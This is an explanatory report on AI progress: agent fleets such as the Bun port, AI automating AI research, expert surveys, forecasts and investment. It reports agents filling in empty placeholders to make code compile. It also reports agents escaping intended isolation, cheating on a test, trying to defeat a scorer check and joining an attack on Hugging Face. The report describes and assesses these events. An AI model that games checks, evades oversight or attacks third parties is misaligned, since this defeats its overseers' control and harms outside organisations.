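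Robot demonstrations have advanced faster than deployments. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who devised household challenges for humanoids said he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras and more training demonstrations. Factory operators also need to know how often a person has to step in. Figure set a target of zero interventions per shift, but without the actual number, readers can't tell how much human work its robots saved by handling 90,000 parts.

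## Reports of agent fleets at work, including in AI research

Most reports on large groups of software agents come from companies that sell the agents, but a few of these reports include what the agents cost and how much work people did.

### Rewriting a program in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used a fleet of AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, another programming language, in May 2026. Bun is a tool for running, packaging and testing JavaScript programs, and its developers had written most of it in Zig. Many of its crashes and memory leaks came from mistakes in releasing memory, which Zig programmers must do by hand. Rust catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

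He set up about 50 workflows that each repeated a cycle of writing and checking code, and up to 64 agents worked at once. In a typical cycle, one agent wrote code, two looked for faults in it and a fourth corrected it. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

The job was unusually easy to divide. There were 1,448 files to translate, and each agent had the original file to work from. After the first draft, an automatic check found about 16,000 errors, or 250 for each of the 64 agents. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the agents had a clear signal of success, which most human work doesn't provide.

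The port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, not counting Sumner's time. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He spent about three hours agreeing on translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, then spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong.

About two minutes into the full run, agents that shared a folder began undoing one another's work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. A single instruction could mislead dozens of agents at once or correct them all.

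The new version passed every test on all six platforms before Sumner adopted it. It also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have missed faults that a differently trained reviewer would have caught. Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed that the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on his own computer already contained a version of Bun newer than the last official Zig release.

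Running 64 agents around the clock for 11 days would use about 700 days of agent time, so a lone agent might have needed up to two years. The fleet clearly saved time, but the project can't show whether the fleet's work was also better than a single agent's would have been. Copying an existing program is also easier than designing a new one.

### Other projects with a price

In one Anthropic research project, agents closed 97% of a measured research gap in 800 hours for about $18,000, while two people closed 23% of it in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two people working full time put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as much working time. The agents were cheap, at about $22 an hour, but the comparison doesn't show that they were better researchers hour for hour.

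In April 2026, Claude also produced more than 800 software fixes, which Anthropic estimated at four years of human work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That is a little over one working day per fix. Small, separate jobs like these suit a fleet for the same reason that Bun's files did.

Such projects should soon become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending on chips stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed job at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a port like Bun's would cost about $10,000 in two years and $650 in four. By then, Sumner's 11 days of attention would cost more than the computing.

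### Cooperation that nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some of them found a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

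The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves without a designer. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others delegated parts of their assignments, and the group developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk because the results would help the rest. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Evans and colleagues predicted that large groups of agents will need roles and rules. That now looks more plausible, although these agents used theirs to get around a test.

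It is much weaker evidence about capability because METR couldn't compare the group with a single agent that had the same computing power, time and access. The counts are also approximate, since the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable.

The group's main project also rested on a mistake. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title that agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. But they assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they got their answers, and they spent days trying to defeat that check. METR believes OpenAI never built it. Hundreds of agents worked on the problem without correcting the assumption, as the averaging formula predicts when agents' errors are strongly correlated.

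The choice of model may have mattered as much as the number of agents. Greenblatt attributes most of the activity to an unreleased OpenAI model that the company calls "highly persistent", and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in these tests never joined the conversation.

### Did the society beat its best member?

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, has far more members but much less cooperation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used it to measure collective intelligence, which they define by comparing a group with its best member:

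g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces alone on problem x, and g is what the group produces when its members interact according to some structure I. This standard is harder to meet than Woolley's *c*, which compares groups only with other groups.

The standard depends on how researchers pick the best member. In the earlier example of three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time, the majority vote is right 64.8% of the time, which beats every member on average. But at least one of the three is right on 93.6% of questions, and no vote could match a "best member" chosen for each question after seeing the results. A fair test would pick the best member on one set of questions and compare it with the group on another.

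Li and colleagues placed their own agents on Moltbook, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post three kinds of task:

| Task | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | Solving very hard exam questions through discussion | The group did far worse than individual frontier models |
| Combining information | Putting together facts from several contributors | Most posts got no response, but agents that did respond often combined the facts correctly |
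| Basic interaction | Simple coordination, such as counting in sequence | Most posts got no reply, and many replies ignored the conversation |

So the society didn't come close to beating its best member. But Li and colleagues compared it with individual frontier models, which may be stronger than most of the models that Moltbook's members run on. The agents also had no reason to answer a stranger's exam question. The middle row suggests that they were mostly able to help but didn't take part, so the test measured participation more than reasoning.

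Lu and colleagues found that participation on Moltbook was also uneven. On a scale where 1 means every member takes part equally, Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for face-to-face contact among 403 people at an event. About two thirds of the agents showed at least one sign of belonging to a coordinated set of fake accounts, and removing those agents cut the average conversation from about ten participants to between five and six. Moltbook is therefore a poor guide to what a well-run society of agents could do.

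Lu and colleagues tested whether the structure of conversations was the cause by running 1,040 simulations in which simple rule-following agents could adopt a new norm. When 5% of the agents held the norm at the start, it spread to about 91% of them if they met in pairs, but to less than 2% if they met in groups of three or five and followed the majority. With 15% at the start, groups of three reached about 97%. The structure can therefore determine whether an idea spreads. But pairs spread the norm more easily than groups, so the results don't show that more group discussion would help. The simulations also left out the pattern Lu and colleagues found on Moltbook, in which many agents comment on a few popular accounts.

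The difference between Moltbook and the OpenAI incident probably has more to do with goals. Moltbook's active agents each wrote about 32 posts and comments on average between January and March 2026. The agents in the incident each sent about 58 messages and files in less than a week, and they had similar tasks and gained from one another's discoveries.

Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that nobody has yet built a real agent society. They think one needs members with their own objectives, shared rules, the freedom to make decisions, and a large population that keeps interacting. Bun's fleet lacks the first of these, because its writers and reviewers existed only to finish the port. If Lee and colleagues are right, Evans and colleagues' forecast of an intelligence explosion through societies of agents remains untested. The successes so far have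 come from teams with one goal and an automatic way to check progress.

### AI systems doing AI research

If a fleet can do AI research, it might produce the next advance in any of the other directions, such as a better way to scale language models or a better robot policy. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a separate route to more capable AI. This route needn't involve full automation. They think models that help make training data for their successors are probably already part of a loop in which AI improves AI.

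OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. As evidence, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, counting eight hours as a day. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

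An hour of agent work isn't equal to an hour of human work, though. An agent may finish in minutes what takes a person a day, or spend a day on something a person would have abandoned. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise says that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI's data on results are more useful. Agents' success rates rose between January and July, including on harder tasks. But over the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and counted only tasks with a clear outcome. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents produced, and the company says people still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

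Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't make research five times faster. If coding took up a quarter of the process and agents did it instantly, the whole process would be only about a third faster by Amdahl's law. The Next Web reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers its own estimate of the productivity gain too high.

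### When would the loop sustain itself?

Suppose that AI systems did all of the research on algorithms. Each time they doubled the efficiency of algorithms, a company could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips to look for the next doubling. But improvements tend to get harder to find, so whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much more research each doubling takes than the last.

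If the first doubling takes 12 months and the second takes 1.5 times as much research, twice as many researchers will finish the second doubling in 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months. The table continues this calculation for several hypothetical cases.

| Research needed for each doubling | Increase in research output when the number of AI researchers doubles | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
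| 1.5 times the last | 2 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 2 times the last | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times the last | 2 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |
| 1.5 times the last | 1.4 times | 12, 12.9, 13.8, 14.8 |

In the top row, the times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 48 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. They don't expect it to last long in practice, because physical systems run into limits that flatten growth into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

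The bottom row has the same supply of ideas as the top one, but doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by only 1.4. This could happen if researchers have to share a fixed supply of chips for experiments or wait for people to review their work. A modest bottleneck is enough to turn an accelerating loop into one that slows down.

OpenAI's figures suggest that computing power is a bottleneck. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other experiments onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This is what one would expect if they had more experiments than chips to run them on. Each researcher also ran more experiments in 2026 than before, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had grown significantly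 too.

The reports therefore show AI speeding up parts of AI research, but they don't show that progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips and people stopped growing. To test whether it would, a company would have to measure how much its algorithms improve per unit of computing power as agents take over more of the work. Lines of code and agent hours measure activity, which can rise while the improvements get smaller.

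### Better models, more computing power or better organisation

Sumner's project used a new model, a large budget and an elaborate system of writers and reviewers, and he thinks it wouldn't have been practical a year earlier. The project had no comparison runs, so it can't settle whether to credit the model, as supporters of scaling can, or the teamwork, as supporters of agent societies can. OpenAI's research has the same problem, since its models, computing power and researchers' use of parallel agents all grew over the same months.

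Earlier experiments found that a team's advantage over one agent depends on the task and often shrinks when both have the same budget. But those experiments used short tasks, whereas a port like Bun's is far too long for one agent to keep the whole project in context. Porting a program about one fiftieth of Bun's size would be a good test, and should take one agent about two weeks and cost roughly $3,300.

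| Run | Model | Organisation | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New | Fleet with reviewers | Full |
| B | A year older | Fleet with reviewers | Full |
| C | New | One agent that reviews its own work | Full |
| D | New | Fleet with reviewers | A quarter |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of the model, A with C the effect of organisation, and A with D the effect of computing power. Every run should have the same tests, tools and amount of human help, and the researchers should repeat each one several times. They should also count the faults found afterwards, because 19 faults in Bun got past a very large test suite.

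The three effects may not simply add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an older model passes 10% of the tests alone and 15% as a fleet, while a newer one passes 40% alone and 95% as a fleet. The fleet adds 5 points with the older model and 55 with the newer one, so organisation would help a lot only once the model is good enough. Testing this would require a fifth run, with the older model working alone.

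A company could test research in a similar way by choosing at random which projects may use agents, giving every project the same number of chips, and having experts judge the results without knowing which projects used agents. If the projects with agents produced better algorithms, AI research by AI would count as a source of advances in its own right. If they only ran more experiments, computing power would probably deserve more of the credit.

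## Expert surveys, forecasts and investment

Nobody has yet run the comparisons that would separate the effects of better models from those of more computing power or better organisation, so much of the debate relies on what informed people expect. Sceptics of scaling often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The results appeared in March 2025 in *Future of AI Research*, a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025).

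### What 76% of respondents doubted

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of survey respondents thought that scaling existing systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The headline mentions only language models, but the survey's phrase was "scaling up current AI approaches", which also covers models trained on video, game-playing systems and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. A respondent who thought a scaled-up video model would reach AGI, but a language model would not, should have rated scaling as likely to work.

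The question was also about reaching AGI, not about the next large gains. A researcher could expect scaling to supply most of the progress for five years and still think it will stop short of general intelligence. Nor does doubting scaling amount to backing any particular alternative. The survey asked about several of those separately:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Embodiment | 75% agreed that it is important for the future of AI research, including 32% who strongly agreed |
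| Robots | 20% thought them essential for research on embodied AI, and 52% thought them useful |
| Teams of agents built on language models | 69% saw potential in collaborative problem-solving, and 51.5% thought this approach essential for sustainable AI |
| Symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and facts | 62% thought they must make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning |
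| Human-like personalities | 24% thought them important for making AI trustworthy |

Support for embodiment is broad but not very strong. Respondents could agree that it matters for research without thinking that a model needs a body to reason, and only a fifth thought that embodied AI research itself needs robots. The chapter on embodied AI argues that an agent that acts can test its ideas about causes, but concedes that embodiment is "not strictly necessary" for this.

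The chapter on agents is also cautious. It says that applications in which AI agents deal with one another have fallen short of researchers' hopes from the 1990s, and that turning language models into agents may produce needlessly complex and expensive systems. About 60% of respondents worried that a language model's general knowledge wouldn't match the needs of a specific system. Their answers don't show whether they expected a team of agents to outperform a single agent with the same budget.

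Support for symbolic methods is the strongest sign of what respondents thought was missing, and these methods aren't among the five directions. Sutton's history suggests their supporters will be disappointed, since learned systems have repeatedly displaced hand-written rules. But AlphaProof shows that learning and formal methods can work well together where exact rules exist.

### Who answered

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research; 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students. They chose which subjects to answer questions on. Slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31%, or about 147 people, answered those on embodied AI. AAAI doesn't say how many answered the questions on agents, but nearly all the percentages in that chapter correspond to whole numbers of people out of 167.

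The 76% is probably a share of those who chose to answer the questions on AGI, although Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* describes it as a share of all 475 respondents. People tend to pick subjects they care about, and 74% of those who answered the questions on embodied AI said the subject was at least somewhat relevant to their own research.

Academics know the unsolved problems firsthand and usually have less money at stake in one company's success. But they also have a professional interest in the answer. Few universities can afford to train the largest models, so academics would have more to contribute if progress depended on new ideas than if it depended on bigger computers.

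Another serious limitation is that the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and before GPT-5 came out. Respondents may have judged "current approaches" by the models of 2024, and many of the gains since have come from methods that were only starting to spread then.

Respondents also said that hype distorts the field. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter of the AAAI report that Brooks chaired, 79% of those who answered disagreed that the current perception of AI matches reality. The chapter takes this to mean that people think too highly of AI, but the question didn't ask whether they think too highly or too little of it. Henry Kautz, who chaired another chapter, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems and that perception lags the technology by a year or two, so he would also have had to disagree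 with the statement.

### Newer surveys

Cybernews, a technology news site, asked 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026 how AGI might be reached. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they are enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence needs a breakthrough.

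Opinion seems to have moved towards current methods since the AAAI survey, but the AAAI and Cybernews results aren't directly comparable. Cybernews offered a middle answer, asked whether a breakthrough is necessary rather than how likely scaling is to succeed, and recruited different people. With only 103 respondents, its 52.4% figure also has a margin of error of about ten points either way, even if the sample is representative.

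The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. About 23 respondents said that AGI already exists, but only about 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three thought the field had reached AGI without being sure that its methods could do so. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which respondents could interpret in very different ways.

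AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, mainly asks when they expect advances to happen. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on its fourth survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues, and 10% replied. After screening, it analysed 1,580 responses. The group thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

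Respondents estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their estimate was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 by the end of 2024. The largest shift was between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came before and after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that researchers became more optimistic because of what language models could do, though they weren't asked for their reasons.

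Respondents to the same survey gave 2098 as the 50% date for machines being able to automate every occupation, 56 years after their date for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply. If machines could do that, it's hard to see which occupations would take another half-century. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap, which is a good reason to pay more attention to changes in the survey's dates than to the dates themselves.

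The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later date for AGI, although its definition looks easier to meet. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute's definition of AGI covers only mainly non-physical occupations. In every one of them, a system must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

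The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, the overall chance of AGI by these estimates reaches 50% later, in about 2057. That is when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065.

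The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published highlights include only the dates for AGI. They also report that about 68% of experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. That doesn't offer much encouragement to advocates of affective AI, but the forecast is about people, and emotional data could still improve a model.

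The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats three paths to 2030 as plausible, without choosing among them. Progress could slow or level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at about its current pace, or speed up sharply if AI systems accelerate AI research. The report's experts therefore think scaling could continue but isn't guaranteed to.

### Forecasts that were too low

The record of recent forecasts gives some reason to doubt the sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from November and December 2025 that asked about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert thought the best model would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

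The forecast was off by years, but by only about three problems. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, but different ones, so together they had already solved three. On a test this small, one good model can make the progress forecasters expected over five years.

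In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task the best AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. This time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

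The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success, and superforecasters gave 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than ten months even at METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months. The experts' median therefore implied either that progress would slow sharply almost at once or that METR's latest measurement was misleadingly high.

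The institute also found that both domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Its 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions about several kinds of risk, including AI. Overall, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters over those three years.

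Recent forecasts have been too low for digital tasks that a program can grade, while some well-known forecasts for machines in the physical world have been too high. Brooks, for example, describes researchers who studied what would happen to truck drivers displaced by self-driving trucks, using predictions that proved wildly optimistic about when the trucks would arrive. If both patterns hold, people have tended to underestimate scaling where it already works best and overestimate how soon robots will follow.

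That weakens the AAAI result but doesn't reverse it. People who underestimate next year's benchmark scores may also underestimate how far current methods can go. But a model can beat every forecast on programming tests and still lack something that general intelligence requires, and the AAAI question was about general intelligence.

### Two forecasts from Stanford

Forecasts about the direction of progress are harder to grade than forecasts of dates and scores, because forecasters seldom specify what would count as failure. Two from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) are old enough to try grading. One of them, *What's Next in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presented three areas in which its organisers expected the most important and exciting research of the decade: foundation models, AI trained in physical or simulated worlds, and accountable AI, meaning systems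 that protect privacy and make decisions people can understand.

Foundation models were clearly a good choice, though not a daring one, since GPT-3 was already two years old and Stanford researchers had coined the term. The second choice has done moderately well. Robots have become more general, but the largest gains described so far came from recordings of people and web video rather than simulated worlds. Christopher Manning, one of the hosts, also said that huge amounts of digital data wouldn't be enough and that models should learn more as babies do. That remains untested, because most robot models still learn by imitation.

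Accountable AI is hard to grade as a source of capability because its purpose is to make systems easier to trust. The list's main omission was the combination of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that produced much of the progress after 2024. The announcement contained a hint of it, as Manning looked forward to hearing about InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had improved with reinforcement learning.

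Stanford HAI's *Predictions for AI in 2025* (2024) collected more specific forecasts from several professors. James Landay expected agents that operate a computer for their users to become more useful, and they did. But he also thought that large models were "improving slowly" and that changing this would require major breakthroughs in architecture. Stanford published his forecast on 23 December 2024, three days after OpenAI announced the results of o3, the reasoning model that surprised Bengio.

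Landay had a point about the models available at the time, since some of the largest training runs that followed were disappointing. But he was wrong that progress required a new basic architecture, because METR's time horizons then grew faster without one.

Russ Altman predicted a "general contractor" model that would deal with the customer and pass work to expert models. Anthropic's research system works much like this, but its sub-agents ran on a general model, not on the specially trained models Altman imagined. His prediction about specialists has been mostly wrong so far.

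James Zou expected a significant shift in 2025 from single models to teams of AI agents with diverse expertise, which he called more reliable and effective than one model. His evidence was the Virtual Lab, in which an AI "professor" led a team of AI scientists to design small antibody-like proteins. Laboratory tests confirmed that some of the proteins bound to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. The Virtual Lab was not compared with a matched single agent, however, and Kim, Gu and colleagues later found that teams did no better than one agent on average. In June 2026, Stanford HAI's news page reported on the CooperBench experiments under the headline "AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork".

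Each of these professors named a direction that attracted a great deal of work, but they did worse at predicting how much it would improve performance. This is probably typical, since researchers can see what their colleagues are starting to work on but not whether it will succeed.

### Where the money goes

Investors have to back their opinions with money, and the amounts are very unequal. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Companies that pursue other directions have announced much smaller sums. The table lists a large funding round for each of six of them, up to March 2026:

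| Direction | Company | Amount and date |
|---|---|---|
| World models | AMI Labs | $1.03 billion, March 2026 |
| World models | World Labs | $1 billion, February 2026 |
| Robots | Figure | More than $1 billion, September 2025 |
| Robots | Physical Intelligence | $600 million, November 2025 |
| Human-AI collaboration | humans& | $480 million, January 2026 |
| Automated laboratories | Periodic Labs | $300 million, September 2025 |

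These add up to about $4.4 billion, a little over two days of the four large companies' planned spending. Other start-ups and later rounds would raise the total, but even ten times as much would equal only about three weeks of that spending.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in confidence, because a company could double its data centres without having decided which kind of model to run in them. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that also support search engines, advertising, cloud storage and models that customers already use. Start-ups rent some of the same computers to train robots and world models. Large companies also pay for alternatives themselves: Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build "massive generative models that simulate the world", according to Transformer, and NVIDIA built DreamZero.

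A start-up's funding doesn't mean that its investors think it will probably succeed. Suppose they value a company at $4.5 billion and believe it would be worth $500 billion if its method replaced language models. Ignoring later dilution and the wait for a return, they break even at a 0.9% chance of success. An investor can sensibly put money into both a chipmaker and a company that expects language models to fail.

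Financial interests also affect what people say. LeCun raises money on the claim that language models are a dead end, while OpenAI and Anthropic raise it on the claim that they aren't. Li's company sells models of three-dimensional space, and its backers include Autodesk, which makes design software. None of this makes their arguments wrong, and people often found companies because they already believe in an idea, but founding one gives them a financial reason not to change their minds. In the Brooks chapter's survey, 74% of respondents said that hype drives the direction of AI research, which suggests that money and attention also shape the work of people with no shares to sell.

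Not all experts expect the spending to continue at its recent pace. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from late 2025, the median expert predicted that the world's hyperscale data centres, those that consume at least 100 megawatts each, would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. If chips become 1.5 times more energy-efficient each year and AI keeps the same share of the power, AI's computing power would grow only about 1.75-fold a year, compared with roughly fourfold for the largest training runs so far. AI could take over a larger share of the data centres for a while, but this forecast leaves much less room for scaling than the companies' budgets suggest.

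Investment also influences the advances it is used to predict. A direction with over 150 times the funding can try more ideas, hire more researchers and train larger models, so it will probably produce more of the next advances even if robots or world models would have achieved more per dollar. Companies could test this by giving a small team with a rival method the same computing budget as one of their own scaling projects and publishing both results.
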